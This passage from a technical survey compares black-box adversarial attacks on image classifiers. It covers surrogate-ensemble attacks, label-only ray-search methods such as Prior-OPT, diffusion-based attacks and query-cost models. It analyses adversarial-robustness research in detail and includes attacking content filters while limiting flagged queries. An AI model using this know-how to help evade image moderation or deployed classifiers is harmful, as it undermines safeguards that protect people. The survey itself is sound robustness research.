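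The abstract in the conference proceedings gives 17 settings, while the project site gives 16. The proceedings abstract is the version of record, so 17 is the number to cite. The site's summary mentions six scenarios, which are probably the three above on each of two datasets.

Two kinds of baseline show what the target's replies add: query-free attacks, which are ordinary transfer attacks, and the plain average, which gives every surrogate equal weight and queries the target only to check for success. Comparing the plain average with the query-free attacks shows the benefit of checking, and comparing a published attack with the plain average shows the benefit of adapting to the replies.

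Checking images against the target is useful in itself, because running a transfer attack for too long can spoil an image that already fooled the target. An attacker who checks along the way can keep the image that worked.

### What the benchmark found

In every scenario, the existing methods did worse than the baselines. Brau and colleagues state their conclusion about queries more strongly in the poster than in the abstract. The poster says that refinement "never improves over the naïve-average", while the abstract says that it offers "little to no benefit". The abstract's wording is safer to repeat because it allows for a small gain in some settings.

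The choice of surrogates had a much larger effect. Homogeneous pools transferred well, but success fell sharply when the surrogates came from other families. Brau and colleagues conclude that the surrogates' resemblance to the target explains most of the gains reported in earlier papers, more than the design of the attacks does. Tang (2024) had already found in *Ensemble Diversity Facilitates Adversarial Transferability* that the average performance of existing ensemble attacks drops sharply when the models are of different kinds. Those were transfer attacks, so the loss does not depend on how an attack uses its queries.

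The benchmark averages query counts over successful attacks only, which can make an attack that often fails look more efficient than it is. The comparison with the plain average is most informative where the plain average has a higher success rate than a rival within the same query budget.

### Why averaging is hard to beat

A simple model shows when adjusting the weights could pay off. Suppose there are N surrogates whose gradients have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. This is nearly true of ordinary ImageNet classifiers. If surrogate i's gradient has cosine aᵢ with the target's, the weighted sum of all the surrogate gradients has cosine

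Σ wᵢaᵢ / √(Σ wᵢ²)

With equal weights, the squared cosine is N · mean(a)². The best possible weights are proportional to the aᵢ and give N · mean(a²). Perfect weights therefore multiply the squared cosine by

mean(a²) / mean(a)² = 1 + (standard deviation of a / mean of a)²

Perfect weights help only to the extent that some surrogates are much better aligned with the target than others. Suppose one surrogate in a pool of 20 has a cosine of 0.1 and the other 19 each have a cosine of 0.01. Perfect weights would then multiply the squared cosine by about 2.8. But BASES moves the weights by only roughly 10% in 50 queries, and raising the good surrogate's weight by 10% while lowering all the others by 10% would multiply the squared cosine by only 1.13.

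Enlarging the pool has a bigger effect and takes no queries. With equal weights and equal alignment, the squared cosine is proportional to the number of surrogates N, so increasing N from four to 20 multiplies it by five. The model covers a single gradient step and ignores differences in gradient length, so these numbers are only a guide, but they agree with the benchmark's finding that the pool matters far more than the refinement.

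The model also suggests an objection to the benchmark. If all the surrogates in the homogeneous scenario resemble the target about equally, and none in the heterogeneous scenario resemble it, then adjusting the weights should help little in either. It should help most in a mixed pool where one surrogate closely resembles the target but the attacker can't identify it in advance. BASES's pool is more like this. Cai and colleagues say the method requires a diverse pool, but they consider this a minor limitation for image classification because so many pretrained models are available.

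A fair test of refinement would therefore include a mixed pool and weight changes large enough to single out one surrogate. The experiment with stored images gives some idea of what to expect, because it used the mixed pool of 20 and images never adapted to the targets still succeeded against most of them.

### Larger budgets and harder goals

*TransferBench* examines attacks said to succeed with only a few queries. The target's replies do help when an attack can make thousands of queries. In the 2022 re-run, for example, GFCS with one surrogate failed on most images against Inception-v3 unless it could fall back on other directions.

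BASES uses the target's replies only to adjust the weights on its surrogates, so if no weighting produces an image that fools the target, further queries don't help. GFCS's fallback and Square Attack use the replies to change the image directly, in many more directions, so they can keep improving it for thousands of queries.

Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy measured this limit in *RobustBlack*. Doubling the number of queries raised BASES's success rate on an adversarially trained ResNet-50 only from 13.76% to 14.05%. TREMBA, which searches a larger space (the inputs of its trained generator), improved from 32.67% to 37.79%. These runs evidently used a looser bound than the paper's main experiments, since their success rates are much higher.

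The benchmark is a weak test of attacks that estimate gradients. Subspace Attack is the only clear example among its eight attacks, and P-RGF is not included. Subspace Attack needed hundreds of queries per success in its original ImageNet experiments, so it will score poorly if the budget suits attacks that need only a few, however well it uses its surrogates. At large budgets, the baseline to beat would be the plain average followed by a search on the images it fails on.

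Targeted attacks leave more room for refinement than untargeted ones. BASES's first attempt nearly always worked in untargeted attacks, but it failed on 46% of images in targeted attacks on VGG-19. The intended class also matters. On DenseNet-121, Cai and colleagues needed an average of 1.02 queries when they aimed for the class that the target model ranked second, and 2.20 when they aimed for the one it ranked last, with a success rate of 97%. A test that always aims for the second-ranked class would make refinement look useless because almost every attack ends at the first query.

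BASES changed the top label that Google's image-recognition service gave to 91 of 100 images, using an average of 2.9 queries, even though the service's training data and most of its labels were unknown. This result doesn't show whether using the queries to adjust the surrogates' weights helped, because using them only to check whether the attack had succeeded could have produced the same average.

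### Robust targets

Brau and colleagues conclude only that attacking robust targets remains an open problem. *RobustBlack* gives success rates for untargeted attacks on 5,000 ImageNet images with an L∞ bound of 4/255, a quarter of the bound in the BASES experiments. Djilani and his co-authors first ran 13 attacks against an ordinary ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained one. They then ran 14 attacks against nine robust models, although the abstract gives the number of defences as eight.

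With ten ordinary surrogates, BASES fooled the ordinary ResNet-50 on 81.08% of images and the adversarially trained one on 2.83%. Square Attack, which has no surrogates, fooled the adversarially trained model on 16.05%. Against this target, Square Attack therefore did better with the model's replies alone than BASES did with the replies and ten poorly matched surrogates. AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks with access to the model's internals, reached 43.84%, which shows that many more images were vulnerable than any of the black-box attacks found.

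Using robust surrogates moved BASES ahead of Square Attack on Swin-L, a robust transformer and the strongest single model in the study. BASES succeeded on 1.26% of images with ordinary surrogates and 12.55% with robust ones, while Square Attack succeeded on 8.65%. The robust pool apparently contained only two models, so BASES improved about tenfold with a fifth as many surrogates. One of the two was Swin-B, a smaller version of the target with the same kind of training, so the gain reflects shared architecture as well as robustness.

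The same robust pool cut BASES's success rate against the ordinary ResNet-50 from 81.08% to 17.94%, though part of that drop may be due to the smaller pool. The transfer attack GHOST gives a cleaner comparison because it used one surrogate at a time, in ordinary and robust versions of the same architecture. Switching to the robust version lowered its success rate on the ordinary ResNet-50 from 49.36% to 17.95% and raised it on Swin-L from 0.53% to 8.16%.

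Resemblance to the surrogates can even weaken a defence. The model ranked second in the study for resistance to AutoAttack blends the outputs of a robust network and an ordinary one. BASES and several transfer attacks fooled it more often than they fooled much lower-ranked models with plain adversarial training. Djilani and colleagues suspect that the ordinary network is the cause, since most of these attacks build their images on ordinary surrogates.

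## Attacks that see only labels, and what a query costs

Most of the attacks compared so far use the target's class scores. When the target returns only a label, the attacker sees no change until the image crosses the decision boundary, the surface where the predicted class changes. Two recent attacks, Prior-OPT and PARS-OPT, use surrogates to make up for the missing scores. Their papers report beating 11 and 13 other methods, but nine of the methods in each list had no surrogate. Without surrogates, the new attacks lose much of their lead, though in some targeted tests the surrogates made the attack worse.

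### Turning labels into a distance

Prior-OPT, from *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors*, belongs to a family called ray-search attacks. The attacker picks a direction θ and asks how far the image has to move that way before the target gets it wrong:

g(θ) = the smallest λ > 0 at which the target misclassifies x + λθ/‖θ‖

The attacker looks for the direction θ with the smallest g(θ). To measure g(θ), the attacker runs a binary search, starting with one distance where the label is right and one where it is wrong, then repeatedly testing the midpoint. This turns a series of labels into a number that usually changes smoothly with θ, so the attacker can estimate the gradient of g.

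Each value of g takes many queries, however, and a slope requires two values. Sign-OPT, an attack from 2020, settles for the sign of the slope, which takes one query. The attacker changes θ slightly and tests the new direction at the old distance. If the label is still correct, the boundary is farther away in that direction. Otherwise it is closer. Adding up q random directions, each multiplied by its sign, gives an estimate whose expected squared cosine with the true gradient is

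(2(q − 1)/π + 1) / D

This is about 64% of the q/D that exact slopes would give.

A surrogate's gradient fits into the same scheme. The attacker first finds the surrogate's own boundary along θ, which takes no queries to the target. At that point, the surrogate's scores for the correct class and the best wrong class are equal. The paper proves that the gradient of the gap between them, taken with respect to θ, is parallel to the gradient of the surrogate's version of g. One step of Prior-OPT then goes as follows:

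1. Compute this gradient for each of the s surrogates, draw q − s random directions, and make all q perpendicular to one another.
2. Find the sign for each random direction with one query, and add the signed directions up into a single vector.
3. Measure the actual slope of g along that vector and along each surrogate direction, using binary search.
4. Multiply each of these directions by its slope, add them up, and move θ the opposite way.

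With one surrogate whose gradient has cosine a with the target's, the expected squared cosine is

a² + (1 − a²) · (2(q − 2)/π + 1) / (D − 1)

For a = 0.1, D = 150,528 and the paper's q = 200, this is 0.0108, about 13 times the value without a surrogate. Matching the surrogate's gradient using only signs would take about (π/2)a²D, or 2,364 queries, compared with 1,505 when the target returns scores. A surrogate therefore replaces more queries when the target returns only labels, although measuring its slope takes a binary search instead of a single query.

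Prior-Sign-OPT, a variant that uses fewer queries per gradient estimate, uses only the sign for the surrogate's direction too. This gives every direction the same weight, so the attack can't take full advantage of a very good surrogate. For a 32×32 colour image and q = 200, in theory it outperforms Sign-OPT only if a is between about 0.014 and 0.61.

### The 11 and the 13

*Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, by Xu, Cheng and colleagues, introduces PARS-OPT. Prior-OPT's four authors all worked on this paper too.

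| New attack | Baselines without surrogates | Baselines with surrogates |
|---|---|---|
| Prior-OPT | Sign-OPT, SVM-OPT, HSJA, TA, G-TA, GeoDA, Evolutionary, SurFree, Triangle Attack | BBA, SQBA |
| PARS-OPT | Sign-OPT, HSJA, TA, GeoDA, Evolutionary, SurFree, AHA, QEBA, CGBA-H | BBA, SQBA, Prior-Sign-OPT, Prior-OPT |

Only two of the surrogate-based baselines come from other groups. One of them, BBA, normally combines surrogate gradients with smooth noise patterns and regional masks, but the Prior-OPT paper turned off the noise patterns and masks. This isolates BBA's use of the surrogate but makes it a weaker baseline. Both baseline lists also omit CISA, the top-performing label-only attack in BlackboxBench.

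Both papers fix the number of queries and report the mean distortion, which is the average L2 size of the change over 1,000 images. A label-only attack normally shrinks a change that already fools the target, so every image has a distortion and hard images stay in the average. The success rate is the share of images whose distortion is below √(0.001·D), the same bound Lord and colleagues used.

The choice of surrogate-free baselines affected the comparison. The first paper's 11 such baselines did not include QEBA, from 2020. When Xu and colleagues tested QEBA on Inception-v4, its mean distortion was 16.5 after 2,000 queries and 3.66 after 10,000, lower than the 18.1 and 4.03 for Prior-OPT with one surrogate. Prior-OPT with one surrogate did better than QEBA at 4,000 and 6,000 queries, and with two surrogates it did better throughout.

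### Taking the surrogate away

PARS-OPT adds momentum to Prior-OPT. It keeps a second direction that accumulates past steps, and estimates the gradient at a point between that direction and the current one. It also uses a fixed step size instead of searching for one each time. PARS-OPT without surrogates is called ARS-OPT. Without surrogates, Prior-OPT's estimate would point the same way as Sign-OPT's, and both attacks used 200 directions per estimate. The results can therefore be arranged by algorithm and by number of surrogates.

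The table gives the mean distortion in untargeted attacks after 2,000 and 10,000 queries. "Plain" means Sign-OPT or Prior-OPT, and "momentum" means ARS-OPT or PARS-OPT.

| Surrogates | Inception-v4, plain | Inception-v4, momentum | Swin, plain | Swin, momentum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.23 / 8.79 | 46.60 / 9.30 | 53.40 / 9.90 | 41.91 / 7.21 |
| One | 18.13 / 4.03 | 14.02 / 3.82 | 39.45 / 9.62 | 29.26 / 5.01 |
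| Two | 13.42 / 3.12 | 9.91 / 3.05 | 17.98 / 4.90 | 12.73 / 3.23 |

Reading down a column shows the effect of adding surrogate models, while comparing neighbouring "plain" and "momentum" entries shows the effect of the algorithm. On Inception-v4, nearly all of the improvement by 10,000 queries comes from the surrogates, and momentum alone slightly increased the distortion. On the transformer Swin, the first surrogate, ResNet-50, did almost nothing for the plain algorithm but helped the momentum version. Comparing PARS-OPT's 3.23 with Sign-OPT's 9.90 would combine the two effects. With the same surrogates, changing the algorithm lowers the distortion on Swin from 4.90 to 3.23.

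Xu and colleagues also tested versions that draw their random directions from a space of only 9,408 dimensions. If that space contains a share ρ of the gradient's squared length, the expected squared cosine is multiplied by ρD/9,408. For Swin, this is an improvement whenever ρ is above 1/16. Without a surrogate, the smaller space reduced ARS-OPT's distortion after 10,000 queries from 7.21 to 3.99 on Swin and from 9.30 to 3.92 on Inception-v4. The Inception-v4 result is almost as low as the 3.82 that PARS-OPT reached with a surrogate in the full space.

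In targeted attacks, surrogates made the results worse. After 20,000 queries on Swin, the smaller-space version had a mean distortion of 3.79 with no surrogate, 4.30 with one and 4.80 with two. On Inception-v4, the figures were 7.38, 7.84 and 8.33. Xu and colleagues attribute the surrogate-free version's success to its momentum, but the versions with surrogates have the same momentum. A more likely reason is the number of queries used to measure slopes, since each surrogate direction needs its own binary search at every step. The Prior-OPT paper suggests that this makes Prior-OPT inefficient when the surrogate aligns poorly with the target.

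### Attacks with the same surrogate

Comparing Prior-OPT with SQBA shows how well two algorithms use the same surrogate model. The table gives the mean distortion after 10,000 queries in untargeted attacks, with the success rate in brackets. Sign-OPT uses no surrogate, so its results are the same for both surrogates.

| Target | Surrogate | Sign-OPT | SQBA | Prior-OPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | ResNet-50 | 4.75 (95.9%) | 3.56 (98.9%) | 2.16 (100%) |
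| Inception-v4 | Inception-ResNet-v2 | 8.79 (89.8%) | 7.42 (93.0%) | 4.03 (99.1%) |
| ViT | ResNet-50 | 4.57 (98.3%) | 5.20 (95.7%) | 5.20 (97.3%) |
| ViT | ConViT | 4.57 (98.3%) | 4.45 (98.3%) | 3.75 (99.2%) |
| Swin | ResNet-50 | 9.90 (74.7%) | 7.56 (83.2%) | 9.63 (73.0%) |
| Swin | ConViT | 9.90 (74.7%) | 5.88 (91.0%) | 5.56 (91.8%) |

Prior-OPT is clearly the better algorithm when the surrogate resembles the target. But with ResNet-50 as the surrogate for transformer targets, it lost to SQBA on Swin and to Sign-OPT, which uses no surrogate, on ViT. The paper's other experiments are also mixed. SQBA and Prior-Sign-OPT did best on CIFAR-10, and in L∞ attacks Sign-OPT ended with less distortion than Prior-OPT with two surrogates on Inception-v4, ViT and GC ViT.

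On Swin, increasing the number of surrogates from one to five reduced Prior-OPT's distortion from 9.63 to 4.90, 3.69, 2.85 and 2.58. The largest drop came from adding the second surrogate, ConViT, which is a transformer like Swin, to the first, ResNet-50. ConViT alone gives 5.56, so replacing ResNet-50 with ConViT would achieve 86% of the reduction that came from using both. On ResNet-101, where the first surrogate already had a similar architecture to the target, the other four only reduced the distortion from 2.16 to 1.61.

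Both papers also tested attacks on CLIP, which did not learn from ImageNet labels. After 10,000 queries, Sign-OPT succeeded on 19.4% of images and ARS-OPT on 30.7%. With ResNet-50 as a surrogate, Prior-OPT succeeded on 51.4% and PARS-OPT on 65.8%. ImageNet surrogates can therefore help attack a model trained very differently. But the test may overstate how much they help, because the Prior-OPT experiment used only images that CLIP and all five candidate surrogates classified correctly.

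### A better starting point

In untargeted attacks, Prior-OPT can start from a random direction or from one that PGD, a standard gradient attack, finds on the surrogate. The Prior-OPT paper gave SQBA and BBA the same PGD start in an appendix. These are the success rates after 1,000 queries on ResNet-101, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate:

| Attack | Usual start | PGD start |
|---|---|---|
| SQBA | 78.7% | 88.5% |
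| BBA | 47.6% | 89.8% |
| Prior-OPT | 42.0% | 94.6% |

Prior-OPT came last with a random start but first when all three attacks had equal starts, and the gaps between them were then much smaller. Most of the early success evidently comes from transfer. But a transferred start can become a disadvantage later. On Inception-v4, it more than halved Prior-OPT's distortion at 1,000 queries, but at 10,000 queries distortion was 4.55 with it and 4.03 without it.

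Neither paper tests the label-only counterpart of Hybrid-Square, which is Sign-OPT run from the transferred start. That test would show how much Prior-OPT gains from using the surrogate throughout the search.

Even with equal starts, which attack does better can depend on the measure. After 1,000 queries against GC ViT, with ConViT as the surrogate, SQBA had the lower mean distortion (15.7 versus 16.9), but Prior-OPT had the higher success rate, bringing 63.2% of images below the distortion threshold versus 50.2% for SQBA. A few images with very large distortions probably raised Prior-OPT's mean.

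Random directions are still necessary wherever the attack starts. In targeted attacks on GC ViT, a version of Prior-OPT that used only ResNet-50's gradient stayed at a 2.3% success rate from 2,000 queries onwards. The full version, which also uses random directions, reached 60.5% after 20,000 queries, about the same as Sign-OPT's 61.2%.

### Labels and scores under one query total

Score-based papers usually count the queries needed to fool the target within a fixed distortion bound, whereas label-only papers report the distortion left after a fixed number of queries. Converting both to success rates at the same bound and query count would allow a single table, but the ranking would still reflect both how well each attack searches and how much the scores help. Attackers who receive only labels also could not use the score-based attacks in the table.

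Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds directly in *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*. Their attacks work inside Stable Diffusion, partly converting a photograph into noise and then turning it back into an image while nudging the intermediate results towards misclassification. The attacks have no limit on pixel changes, so the paper uses FID as one measure of image quality. FID measures how far a set of images departs statistically from a reference set, and lower scores are better.

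Latent-ZOsignSGD uses the target's scores, and Latent-HSJA uses only its labels. The target was ResNet-50, and lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

| Attack | Queries per image | Target's accuracy | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent-ZOsignSGD (scores) | 360 | 20.8% | 59.6 |
| Latent-ZOsignSGD (scores) | 720 | 10.3% | 59.6 |
| Latent-HSJA (labels) | 360 | 37.9% | 67.5 |
| Latent-HSJA (labels) | 720 | 39.4% | 66.0 |
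| Latent-HSJA (labels) | 7,200 | 45.2% | 60.9 |

Chen and colleagues point out that the score-based attack outperforms the label-only attack, Latent-HSJA, even when Latent-HSJA has ten times as many queries. But the larger budget was no advantage, because extra queries made Latent-HSJA look weaker by this measure. Its images lie on the decision boundary, and many return to the correct class when saved with 8 bits per colour value. The more queries the attack uses, the closer its images get to the originals, and the more of them revert.

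Before its images are saved, Latent-HSJA should have a misclassified image for nearly every photograph, since it starts from an image of another class and stays on the wrong side of the boundary. If it left a small safety margin, the target's accuracy could fall close to zero and the order in the table would reverse. The FID results are better evidence that scores help. The score-based attack had a lower FID with 360 queries than the label-only attack with 7,200.

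The paper's main comparison also mixes threat models. Across 11 targets, Latent-ZOsignSGD, a score-based attack, reduced accuracy to 12.1% with 720 queries, while APA-GC, the strongest transfer attack, reduced it to 17.7% with none. At 360 queries, Latent-ZOsignSGD reduced accuracy only to 21.3%, a weaker result than APA-GC's. The APA-GC figure is also an average over single surrogates, so an attacker who tried them all could reduce accuracy further.

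### How much rounding matters

A rough calculation shows why images on the boundary are so fragile. An 8-bit file stores each value as a multiple of 1/255, so rounding changes a value by at most 1/510. If the errors are evenly spread and independent, their standard deviation is

1 / (255 · √12) ≈ 0.0011

The combined error has the same standard deviation in any direction, including straight back across the boundary. The Prior-OPT experiments on ImageNet stop their binary search at a precision of 0.0001. Saving an image this close to the boundary has almost an even chance of moving it back across, assuming the boundary is nearly flat at that scale.

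The remedy is to move the image slightly further along the ray. If the ray meets the boundary at a right angle, an extra 0.005 gives a margin of more than four standard deviations. Mean distortions are between 2 and 10, so the published values would hardly change. A success rate, however, should count only images that still succeed against the target after rounding, and checking this takes one extra query per image.

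### When some queries cost more

All the counts so far treat queries as equally expensive. Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, consider targets such as content filters, where an image that the filter recognises as prohibited may bring a penalty and one that it lets through does not. They call the first kind of query flagged. If a flagged query costs c times as much as an ordinary one, then

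total cost = n_ordinary + c · n_flagged

Suppose attack A sends 900 ordinary queries and 100 flagged ones, and attack B sends 300 of each.

| Cost of a flagged query | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| c = 1 | 1,000 | 600 |
| c = 3 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| c = 10 | 1,900 | 3,300 |

Attack B has the lower total cost when c is below 3, and attack A does when c is above 3. A plain query count is the special case c = 1. Some earlier work counted only flagged queries, which treats c as infinite. Salmani and colleagues report that the resulting attacks can send about a million ordinary queries for every 100 flagged ones. At c = 1,000, those ordinary queries would make up 91% of the total cost. Ignoring them makes sense only if c is far above 10,000.

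About half of the queries in a typical label-only attack are flagged, because both the binary search and the sign tests work close to the boundary. If a flagged query costs c and any other query costs 1, an attack with n queries costs about n(1 + c)/2. Changing c does not change the ranking of two attacks with the same share of flagged queries if both query counts are fixed. If the total cost is fixed instead, a higher c allows fewer queries, and the ranking can change because some attacks make faster progress early on. In one test by Salmani and colleagues, HSJA had a smaller median distortion than GeoDA at c = 2 and a total cost of 10,000 (2.24 against 2.80). At c = 1,000 and a total cost of 250,000, GeoDA had the smaller median distortion (10.80 against 23.72). If half of the queries were flagged, the first budget allowed about 6,700 queries and the second only about 500.

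The price of a flagged query, c, also changes the comparison between label-only and score-based attacks. An untargeted score-based attack that starts from the original image keeps getting the original class until it succeeds. If that class is flagged, nearly all of the attack's queries are flagged, and n queries cost about c·n. Suppose such an attack needs 100 queries, and a label-only attack needs 1,000, half of them flagged. At c = 1, the label-only attack costs ten times as much. At c = 10, it costs 5,500 against 1,000, or 5.5 times as much. Readers can make this adjustment for other values of c only if a paper reports flagged and ordinary queries separately.
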